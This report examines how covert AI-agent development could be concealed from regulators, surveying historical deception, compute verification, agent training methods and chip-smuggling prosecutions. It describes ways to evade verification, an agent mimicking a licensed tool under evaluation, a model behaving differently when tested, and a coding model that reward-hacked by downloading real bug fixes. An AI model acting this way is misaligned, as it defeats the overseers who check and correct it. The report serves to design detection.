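# How the development of AI agents could be hidden, and what would reveal it

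## What would be hidden, and how denial and deception work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools with little human direction. An agent told to handle a company's purchasing might search for suppliers, write to them, compare their offers and place the orders. Tool AI stays within a bounded task, and a person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. An example is a program that marks suspicious patches on an X-ray for a radiologist.

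Under some proposals for governing AI, developers could keep building tools, but governments would forbid autonomous general agents or allow them only under license. Such a rule needs a verifier to check compliance, such as an inspectorate, a regulator or a rival state's intelligence service. It also gives some developers a reason to cheat, since agents can do paid work, and perhaps military work, that tools cannot. A covert project is development that breaks the rule and that its developers hide from those entitled to know about it. States and companies have run covert projects in other fields for at least a century, and evidence on how a rule against agents would fare has to come largely from those projects.

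### The rule and what it would catch

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worries about the kind of AI system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these is easier to keep as a tool.

Other proposals limit training runs by size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. People could keep using the AI they already have. The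 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, a thousand H100s would reach the forbidden level in about a month, and a hundred would reach the monitored level in about three days.

The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to whether a model is an agent, though. A developer can take a finished language model that is legal as a tool and train it further in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model acts, receives a score and learns from it. That extra training can take far less computation than the original run. A FLOP limit would therefore miss some agents and stop some tools. A rule aimed at agents as such needs evidence of purpose, such as the tasks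 a model was trained on, the tools it can call, and the number of steps it takes before a person checks its work.

That evidence is hard to get from outside. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a state can see the broad shape of another state's AI effort, such as its investments in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing. They judged that if states adopted rules on data-center computation immediately, they could not verify them, but that they probably could after five years of serious preparation. Much of that preparation concerns chips, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

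### What an agent project needs

A trace is an observable effect of hidden work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Most of what an agent project consumes would leave a trace that at least one of these methods would detect.

| The project needs | Trace it leaves | Who might pick it up |
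|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipments, import records, resale paperwork | Customs analysts; chips that report their own location |
| Power | Load on the electricity grid, new supply lines | Anyone with grid data or a meter |
| A site | Buildings, cooling units, waste heat | Satellite analysts using visible and infrared images |
| Training tasks | Orders for simulated tasks, contractors who write them, stored transcripts | Inspectors at the developer's offices |
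| Researchers | Job moves, unexplained silence, people who talk | Whistleblower programs; interviewers |
| Money | Large or odd payments for specialized hardware | Banks and financial intelligence units |

The most direct way to estimate how many operations a data center's computers perform is to measure the electricity entering it. Wasil and colleagues caution that this estimate is coarse and may expose only large violations. They cite a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Using this power also makes the chips give off a great deal of heat.

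Insider tips or a single report of an odd transaction can expose hidden activity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that result from their information. In 2016 three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers were awarded $83 million. In the early 2010s one bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. It is uncertain how well these methods would work for hidden AI development. Unlike a bank employee in New York who can call a regulator, an engineer at a guarded state laboratory may have no way to call anyone, which is why Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person.

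Training tasks are the one input that separates an agent project from a tool project of the same size. A program that suggests the next line of code can learn from examples of good code, but an agent needs simulated offices, websites and software projects in which it can act for many steps, and a way to score its actions. Someone has to write or buy these tasks. An inspector could in principle recognize them by reading the training transcripts, but they don't show up in satellite images.

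### Who is hiding, and from whom

A state with a secret project has the most to hide and the strongest means of hiding it, since its officials control the customs records, the police and often the press. But it has to hide the chips, the site, the power supply and the staff all at once, because a rival that finds one will look for the rest. Germany was in a similar position in the 1920s under the Treaty of Versailles. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) recounts that Germany's "Advertising Squadrons", which ostensibly sold skywriting, were the first operational units of the reborn German air force.

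A known company that breaks its declaration has much less to hide, because only the stated purpose of its computation is false. Its data centers are visible, its chips are recorded, and its engineers have a lawful reason to work there. Satellite and customs analysts would find what the company had declared, so detecting the violation would depend on inspectors with access to code, logs and staff.

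A group inside a company could also hide its work from the company's board, safety staff and lawyers. These overseers can enter the building and read the accounts, and the group has no border or police force to protect it. It relies instead on colleagues who trust it and project names that nobody checks. Proposals for international verification are less useful here because they treat a nation as the suspect. Godson and Wirtz describe a similar case in Weimar Germany, where individuals hid weapons and manufacturing equipment on their own initiative and for their own profit, alongside the concealment that officials coordinated.

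The three can occur inside one another. If a research group deceives its board, the board may sign a false declaration in good faith, and the directors will answer interviewers honestly. A state may also shelter a company that it would prefer not to know about.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Denial keeps true information from an observer, while deception gives the observer false information so that they draw the wrong conclusion. Locking a door is denial, and putting a false "boiler room" sign on it adds deception. The two usually go together because, as Godson and Wirtz explain, a false story can work only while the deceiver keeps the accurate information out of reach. The story often uses a cover, which is a real or plausible legitimate activity that explains what the observer sees.

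Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, sorted methods of deception into six types, three that hide what is real and three that show what is false. He and J. Bowyer Bell set them out in *Cheating* (1982), which draws on conjuring, football and zoology as much as on war.

Masking blends a thing into its background or makes it invisible. The Soviet navy once sent a submarine from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered the submarine's. A developer could similarly scatter an agent training run among a cloud provider's ordinary jobs. Repackaging disguises a thing as something else. In the Korean War, the Chinese army renamed its corps as divisions and its divisions as regiments to look weaker than it was. A developer could register agent training as something less worrying. Dazzling confuses observers who already know the thing is there. In 1944,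 General Patton's planners could not conceal that the Third Army was moving to relieve Bastogne, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real. A company under inspection might hand over dozens of near-identical training logs and leave the inspectors to guess which model mattered.

Mimicking, one of the ways of showing, copies the characteristics of something real. At Liège in August 1914, the Germans drew units from five corps, each wearing its own patches, so that some 20,000 men passed for 150,000. An AI agent would be mimicking if it behaved like a licensed tool whenever an evaluator tested it. Inventing creates something new. In the Second World War, British intelligence gave a corpse the identity of a fictitious officer and misleading papers, then let it wash up on the Spanish coast. A research institute that exists only on order forms for chips would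 also be an invention. Decoying gives the pursuer something else to chase, as a bird does when it feigns injury and flutters away from its nest. A state could keep inviting inspectors to an impressive, lawful data center while it ran the covert project in an unremarkable one.

The six methods overlap. Bell and Whaley class the army that carries the branches of Birnam Wood in *Macbeth* as masked while nobody notices it and as dazzling once it starts to march. The broader division between hiding and showing is more useful to a verifier, because whatever a deceiver shows, someone can examine. They argue that all showing involves hiding, but that hiding almost never involves showing. Deceivers also imitate no more than they need to. A hat on a stick copies one characteristic of a soldier, which is enough to draw fire from a distance but does not survive a closer look. An invented institute can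 also be checked up close, since a visitor can ask to meet the staff.

The Soviet military called all of these methods *maskirovka*. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) reports that the Red Army's 1939 regulations used the term to cover concealment, simulation, misinformation and feints. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1988) adds camouflage, cover and the protection of the army's own plans and communications. Under the doctrine, a commander settled on the deception early, as part of the decision to act.

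The Soviet 3rd Guards Tank Army used this method successfully in October 1943, when it moved more than 300 tanks and self-propelled guns about 200 kilometers from a bridgehead on the Dnieper south of Kiev to another north of the city. It left wrecked and dummy tanks in the old positions, and its command posts there kept transmitting routine radio messages. On October 30, two days after the army had gone, a German intelligence map still showed it in the south. Its attack from the north surprised the defenders. Armstrong also records that poor radio discipline repeatedly spoiled other Soviet deceptions in this period. The AI equivalent of the routine radio messages would be papers and job advertisements that a laboratory keeps publishing after its best people have left for a covert project.

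### What the observer believes, and how many ways they can look

It is easier to deceive people by reinforcing a belief they already hold than by changing it. American analysts call this Magruder's principle, after John Magruder, the Confederate general who paraded a small force at Yorktown in 1862 to make it look large. The Union commander facing him already thought he was outnumbered. A regulator who thinks of a firm as a maker of coding assistants will tend to assume that a jump in its training is meant to produce a better coding assistant.

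During the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, Cuban intelligence discredited true reports by letting them reach the CIA through a source it distrusted. The CIA doubted reports from Cuban émigrés because many of them were wild. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how Cuban intelligence intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, held them, and let them go through to Miami in late September. Many of the letters were accurate, but the CIA ignored them because they looked like more émigré rumor.

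A belief can also survive because correcting it would be inconvenient. The Allied commission that inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles from 1920 to 1926 knew of violations but lacked convincing proof that they were systematic. Better sensors would not have helped it much, because the Allied governments accepted the mundane explanations that the Germans offered. When the inspections ended, a British naval inspector told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true," and thanked him for lying in a form that the inspectors could believe. Godson and Wirtz take this as a warning about multilateral treaties, whose members are reluctant to wreck an agreement over a suspicion.

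R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry during the Second World War, observed that deception gets harder as the observer gains more channels of information, and that it fails when the deceiver does not control several of them. When the Soviets hid missiles in Cuba in 1962, they controlled the shipping declarations, the broadcasts and, with Cuban help, the mail, but not the American U-2 aircraft that photographed the missile sites on October 14. A company that files a false account of its training would likewise have to make it agree with the power utility's meter readings, the chip maker's delivery records and what former employees remember.

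Wasil and colleagues express the same hope by comparing the channels to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but cover one another's when stacked. This works only if the holes are in different places. A declaration, a power reading and a set of chip logs count as one channel if the same company prepared all three. Jones's point also works in reverse, because when a deceiver controls several channels, their agreement makes the false story more believable than any one of them could.

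### What concealment costs

Every measure of concealment takes time or money, and somebody may notice the measure itself. This is the hider's dilemma, and the Soviets faced it throughout the Cuban operation. The Soviet General Staff began planning with five officers and used no typists. For months, couriers carried every message about the deployment by hand because even coded radio seemed too risky. Planners named the operation ANADYR, after a river in the far north, and issued skis and fleece-lined parkas to units bound for Cuba. Soldiers spent most of the 18 to 20 days at sea below decks, in temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. In port, crews could unload weapons only at night. The General Staff also had not given its ships passwords for the Cubans who met them, and one captain turned back out to sea rather than let a Cuban patrol boat's crew aboard to guide him in.

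Hansen judges that the deception worked while the ships were at sea, and American agencies estimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at about a quarter of the actual 41,900. But some of the cover stories were weak. Specialists traveled as irrigation and farming experts but knew nothing about either subject. Captains whose ships broke down were to tell anyone who offered help that they were exporting automobiles, though the Soviet Union exported very few. At the port of Mariel, the Soviets built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and everyone living within a mile of the waterfront had to leave home. The wall kept agents on land from seeing the cargo, but it also drew their attention to the area.

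The same thing happens with the evasions that Wasil and colleagues list for AI. A developer can avoid the customs records of new chips by using older ones, but older chips need more electricity for the same computation, which makes the power trace larger. Putting the data center underground hides the roof but requires digging, and private analysts have already spotted tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site in commercial satellite images. A shell company hides the buyer's name, but a bank might report a new firm that orders a lot of specialized hardware. Keeping the staff small reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people to do the work. Godson and Wirtz point out that in a large deception, the deceiver also has to keep many departments to one story and needs some way of learning whether the target believes it, which for a state probably means spying on the verifier.

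Concealment is harder for some developers than for others. A state hiding an entire project has to hide its chips, power, site and people all at once, and each adds another chance of discovery. A company whose data centers are lawful and declared has a cover story that is almost entirely true, so it needs no tunnels or shell companies. It has to misdescribe one training run and rely on the people who know about it to keep quiet.

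## Agent training declared as coding-assistant training

A company that already sells coding assistants would have a good cover for building a general agent, since its customers can confirm that the product exists. The more agent training differs from coding-assistant training, the more the company would have to misdescribe. Developers of recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have published enough about their methods for outsiders to compare the two kinds of training.

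Alibaba's Qwen team released one such model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, in early 2026 and described its training in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Stronger coding models have appeared since, but their developers train them in similar stages.

### How Alibaba trained its coding model

The team started from Qwen3-Next, a general language model already pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. It has 80 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The team continued this pretraining on trillions more tokens, mostly code and technical web pages. The code covered 370 programming languages, and about 600 billion tokens came from whole software projects, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another.

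By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. At that rate, each trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so this stage probably falls in the range where the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval and monitoring.

The training data includes some agent behavior even at this stage. The team mixed in records of an older Qwen model working through coding tasks in several harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The team removed records in which the model failed, never finished or wrote malformed commands.

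The team then trained the model on supervised examples, which are good responses for it to imitate. These included more agent runs that the team had verified by executing them, and questions and answers based on software documentation. To filter the examples, the team had another agent act as a user, run the proposed code and check whether it moved the task forward.

The team then trained four specialist models, of which the software engineering specialist is closest to an agent. It learned by reinforcement learning in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that each held a real software project with something wrong in it. The model read files, ran commands and edited code over many turns. When it stopped, a program ran the project's tests, and the result set the reward. To get enough tasks, the team took real bug fixes from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and planted bugs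 in working projects. They kept a planted bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. This method alone produced about 800,000 tasks.

During this training, the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. The model also learned to cheat by reconnecting its copy of a project to GitHub and downloading the real fix. The team blocked commands that combined a link to the project with words such as "git" or "curl", but left network access on because the model needed it for legitimate work such as installing software. Finally, the team trained a single model to reproduce the skills of all four specialists.

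### What a general agent needs instead

| Stage | Coding model | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text, then mostly code | General text, with less emphasis on code |
| Supervised examples | Records of coding tasks | Records of coding, office and web tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Software projects in sandboxes, scored by tests | Sandboxes that also hold browsers, documents and business accounts, scored by similar programs |
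| Task length | Tens to hundreds of turns | Much the same, sometimes longer |
| Release | A programmer reviews the finished change | The system acts without review |

The same software can train coding assistants and general agents. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) presents a framework that trained models for software engineering, web research and general tool use without any change to its code. The software engineering model had a single tool, a command line. The general model practiced everyday tasks such as placing an order on a shopping site or moving money between accounts. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the coding-agent stage follows a general-agent stage and uses the same learning algorithm.

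Two experiments at the data company Surge AI come close to a direct comparison of office-agent training and coding training. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other office tools, with no software engineering. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained another on 1,700 coding tasks. Both runs used 64 Nvidia H200 chips, the same learning algorithm, eight attempts per task and the same size of adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train instead of the whole model. The coding run used a model about eight times larger and, unlike the office run, no supervised examples. Someone monitoring the chips could notice the difference in model size, but could not tell from it which model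 was editing code and which was editing spreadsheets.

Task length doesn't distinguish agent training from coding-assistant training either. A successful office task took 30 to 40 tool calls, far fewer than the 130 turns that Qwen's coding specialist averaged.

A general agent's training environments differ from a coding assistant's. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, states that the environment determines what an agent can perceive and which actions it can take. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi trained an openly general model on 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 web-search tasks and 50,000 general tasks in simulated applications. If Xiaomi had declared the model a coding assistant, it would have needed to explain the web-search and general tasks.

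Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineering commentary, Moonshot trained nine models, one for each domain at each of three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined them. An inspector who saw only the three coding models would have taken the work for an ordinary coding project.

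Some tasks outside coding plausibly belong in a coding project, though. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, built from five specialists, including one for web search and one for general tasks. The web-search specialist is easy to justify because programmers look things up. Z.ai trained *GLM-5* (2026) in more than 10,000 software environments and added one for making presentation slides, which the model writes as web pages. Even Alibaba's coding project needed a browser operator to check the web pages that its model wrote. The Qwen team had another model choose where to click and what to type into forms, and a program carried out those actions.

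The model needs no extra training to act without review, because nobody approves each command while it works through 130 turns in a sandbox during training. The finished product is a tool only because a programmer reads its work before using it, and the company can remove that step by changing a setting.

### How far coding training carries over

The evidence suggests that coding practice alone makes a model a better general agent, but not a good one. If it were enough, a dishonest developer would not need any suspicious training environments.

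Skills learned on some coding tasks carry over well to others. After training on the 1,700 tasks, the model in Mehta and colleagues' coding run improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. One of these, SWE-Marathon, involves building complete software systems that might take experts up to 400 hours. The model went from completing one task in 20 to five in 20, although none of its training tasks took nearly as long. On Terminal-Bench 3, which includes command-line tasks in science, hardware and media, its score rose from 1.4 to 12.1 percent.

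The run used little computation. It consisted of about 13,800 attempts, each limited to 262,144 tokens. Even if every attempt had reached that limit, the run would have used roughly 10²¹ FLOP, plus some extra for handling long texts. Monitoring under the draft treaty starts at 10²² FLOP.

The evidence for transfer out of coding is thinner. Xiaomi's engineers report that training in about 120,000 coding environments also improved their model on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Surge AI's office run tested transfer into coding. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent, although its training included no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues found that the model also checked its work more carefully, running formal tests in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 38 percent. They did only one training run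 and did not test the gains for statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that some of what agents learn is a way of working that applies in several fields.

Transfer can also fail. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most models trained in one environment also improved in others, but one small model's score on the simulated store WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI, a simple grid world. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) links better transfer to training environments that contain more information and require more complex planning. Real software projects have plenty of both, so they are probably better preparation than a grid world.

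A coding model can perform worse when its harness changes. Training records from one harness helped Qwen's model much less in another, and the team had to train on many formats for tool commands. Kuaishou addressed the problem by varying the harness during reinforcement learning (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). A verifier should therefore not treat a wide variety of harnesses as a sign of a hidden agent project, since honest developers of coding assistants need them too.

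A lawful coding model gives its owner a long head start in building a general agent. But Xiaomi still built 200,000 search and general tasks, which suggests that its engineers did not expect training on coding alone to be enough. A covert project would probably need such tasks too.

### What the checks can tell apart

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cataloged 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Twelve concern organizations that have declared themselves to the verifier, and five concern the use of declared chips. Most could also help check compliance with a rule against agents, though some would distinguish a coding assistant from an agent much better than others.

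Power and network measurements are best at finding work that a company left out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the declared jobs add up to the total computation indicated by power meters and other sensors. Devices on the network could also record the data passing between chips to check whether it matches the declared work. But nobody can yet reliably predict how much power a given job should draw on a given set of machines. The paper also considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while Surge AI's runs used 64 chips.

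These measurements reveal little about a job's purpose. Scher expects that software could enforce a simple ban on new training by sorting jobs by their power draw and memory use, but that most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way. Reinforcement learning makes enforcement harder still, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system, therefore treats overall totals as insufficient evidence and calls for a record of every job.

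With such a record, the verifier can re-run samples of the declared work. The developer stores the full record and gives the verifier a hash of each part, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the part later. The verifier then picks parts at random and has them repeated on computers in a secure room to check whether the results match. If 300 parts are false and the verifier checks 1 percent of all parts, the chance of catching at least one false part is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A developer who falsifies only a few parts will probably escape detection, but a few parts may not be enough to train a useful agent.

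Re-running can show that the declared code and data produced the declared model, but not what the model is for, so an accurate record of agent training would pass. Attempts in sandboxes are also difficult to repeat if the model used the internet, because websites may have changed since, so the developer would have to store every reply the model received. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to spot code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

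Reviewers will often learn little about a model's purpose from the training code, since the same framework can train both coding assistants and other agents. The training data are far more informative. Fixing a failing test is a task that belongs in a coding project, while negotiating with a supplier probably isn't. The programs that score the tasks are also useful evidence, because they show what the developer wanted the model to achieve. Reviewers can examine only the tasks that the company hands over, so re-running training helps to show whether those were the tasks it used.

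Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and evaluating Kimi K3, so people could inspect only a tiny share of them. Scher puts AI-assisted review of code, logs and documents first among the checks on declared organizations, partly because the reviewing system could report violations without revealing trade secrets to inspectors. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had reviewed everything and that nobody had manipulated it.

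Another of Scher's suggestions would make coding assistants a poor cover for agent training. An agreement might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and cap scores on tests of AI research skill, to prevent AI systems from automating AI research. Qwen3-Coder-Next would almost certainly exceed the limit on code.

An evaluator could test a finished coding assistant for unexplained capability. The test would include shopping, scheduling and office tasks, and the evaluator would check whether the model does better than its declared training would predict. This might expose agent training that the company had kept out of its records. But genuine coding training may improve the same skills, so the evaluator would need to know how much improvement to expect from coding training alone. Scher warns that researchers still have little basis for predicting a model's abilities from the resources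 used to develop it. A model might also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Scher concludes that a surprising score can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation.

The remaining checks on declared developers depend mostly on people and paperwork. Inspectors could work full time at an AI company, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Scher considers such statements easy to arrange but useless against a highly competent cheat. Companies could also register research plans in advance. If a company registered a coding assistant but trained a shopping agent, it could not claim to have misunderstood the rule. An inspector could then ask the person who ordered the training tasks why a coding assistant needed them.

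### Why most flagged projects would be honest

Even an accurate check will mostly flag honest projects if few projects are dishonest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 50 declared coding projects is a cover for agent training, and that a check catches 90 percent of covers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest projects. Among 1,000 projects, the check flags 18 of the 20 covers and 98 of the 980 honest projects. Covers therefore make up 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 16 percent.

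The same calculation in general form is

P(cover | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16.

The result is still useful. A flagged project is about eight times as likely to be a cover as one picked at random, and only two of the 884 projects that pass are covers. But a regulator who punished every flagged company would be wrong in about five cases out of six, and the honest companies would soon demand an end to the checks.

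Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more covers. If the check wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest projects, about 65 percent of flagged projects would be covers. Catching every cover while false alarms stayed at 10 percent would raise the share only from 16 to 17 percent. The share also depends on how common covers are. With false alarms at 10 percent, it would be 50 percent if 1 project in 10 were a cover, and about 2 percent if 1 in 500 were. A verifier won't know the true rate, because successful covers are not counted.

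A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 62 percent of the projects that fail both are covers, although the verifier now catches only 16 of the 20 covers. Independence is hard to achieve here because the same innocent activity can mislead both checks. For example, an honest company that trains its coding assistant to use a browser might look suspicious to a data reviewer and also score unusually well on web tasks. An interview or a tip from an employee is more likely to provide independent evidence.

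Technical faults will cause false alarms too, since a hardware error or a bug in the verifier's software can make a re-run fail to match. The working draft on compute verification warns that the checks will lose their power to deter if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. It proposes that both parties agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring the developer to disclose more, until they can settle the cause. That fits the arithmetic above, since a flag at 16 percent justifies asking for more records but not imposing a penalty.

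### Drawing the rule at properties instead of purpose

One could reply that regulators shouldn't ask about purpose and could instead require a license for any system that runs longer than a set time, has access to certain tools or may act without a person's approval. A company would then gain nothing by calling its agent a coding assistant. There should also be fewer false alarms, because inspectors would check these properties instead of guessing at intentions. Scher's observation that the ease of sorting jobs depends on how the rule defines them supports this approach.

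Task length is the weakest of the three properties. Qwen's coding specialist went from 50 turns to 130 during ordinary training, so a limit of 100 would have flagged a genuine coding product partway through. Better agents may also need fewer steps. In Mehta and colleagues' coding run, the median number of steps on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features, fell from 150 to 98 while the success rate rose. The model also got better at jobs lasting many hours without being trained on them, so limiting the length of training tasks would not reliably limit what it can do afterward.

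Tool access is more promising, provided that the rule specifies what the tools can reach and doesn't just count them. The software engineering model in *MCP-Universe RL* had only one tool, a command line, but a command line with an internet connection can send messages, download programs and use other companies' services. Qwen's model used its command line to look up answers. A rule might let a coding assistant change files in a sandbox and install software from an approved list, but require a license for using a payment account or logging in to outside services. Inspectors could check many of these permissions in the product.

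The right to act without approval comes closest to separating an agent from a tool. If the company runs the model on its own monitored servers, logs can show whether someone approved each change and how long they took. A person who approves hundreds of changes an hour is probably not reading them. But the logs cover only declared uses on those servers. A company could also keep a lawful coding model ready for quick conversion into an agent, a strategy familiar from Iran's nuclear program. The working draft on compute verification treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect.

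A rule based on measurable properties would still be better than one based on declared purpose. A company can describe its purpose however it likes, but if it lies about tools and approvals, it has to make the lie match its logs, its product and what its staff say. But the rule would also require licenses for many coding products already on the market, and it would work poorly for models that anyone can download. Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3-Coder-Next, and whoever runs a copy decides which tools it gets and whether anyone reviews its work.

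## Front companies in the Nvidia server cases, 2025–2026

Alibaba gives its coding model away, but a developer that wants to train a copy into an agent still needs chips. If sellers would refuse to supply the developer, someone else has to buy them. A front company is a firm that buys, hires or rents in its own name on behalf of a party that stays hidden. American prosecutions over Nvidia chips show in detail how such firms work, at both small and very large scale.

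Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license from the US Department of Commerce to send the most advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. The rule restricts where chips go, regardless of what anyone trains on them, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agents. They show how well sellers and inspectors can tell a real customer from a false one. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the trade by the research group Epoch AI, smugglers have to deceive only people outside China because selling the chips inside the country is legal.

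### A realtor in Tampa

In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged four men with using Janford Realtor, LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China without a license. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the charges, and what follows is the prosecutors' account.

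Two of the four, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford. The Edge Singapore reports that three of the men found buyers in China, who placed their orders through Janford. The fourth, Brian Raymond, supplied chips through his own electronics business in Alabama. The goods traveled through Malaysia and Thailand, with false paperwork and invented contracts hiding their destination. Prosecutors don't mention any inspector visiting Janford or the supposed recipients, so the deception consisted of documents.

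The group exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard supercomputers with H100s and another containing 50 H200s. More than $3.89 million came from China by wire transfer to pay for the four shipments.

Prosecutors did not say in announcing the charges what had first alerted them. Janford was a poor cover, since a realtor has no use for data-center chips and this one had no property deals to explain its income. But a front only has to satisfy whoever sells to it, and this seller was allegedly part of the scheme. The scheme's weakness was its bank records, which showed a Florida realtor receiving millions of dollars from China.

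The quantities were small by the standards of the trade, but large enough to matter for developing agents. Epoch AI counts the 400 A100s as equal in computing power to 126 Nvidia H100s. A training run on them could pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold within days and its limit on training runs in seven or eight months. The shipment of 50 H200s was nearly as large as the 64 that Surge AI used for each of its agent-training runs.

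### The warehouses of Company-1

The New York case is roughly 600 times as large by value. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that makes AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

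The buyer was a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order, and false documents named Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

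Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not claimed that all of them reached China. They allege in the indictment that most of Company-1's orders did, but they give a dollar figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went there. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) recounts from the indictment that Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive to "run fast" before new export restrictions that were due to start on May 13.

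A company that claims to run data centers makes a better front than a realtor, but only if no one checks where its data centers are. In fiscal 2024, Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer, with $99.7 million in purchases. As its orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to the indictment, as analyzed in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it bought. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor for the first audit, in late 2024.

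A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then, prosecutors allege, the real servers had gone to China, so Sun and Chang filled rented warehouses with non-working copies in Supermicro boxes. Sun's plan called for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. The Supermicro employee responsible for the check was off site, at entertainment that Company-1 paid for. Afterward Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team logged 2,107 servers.

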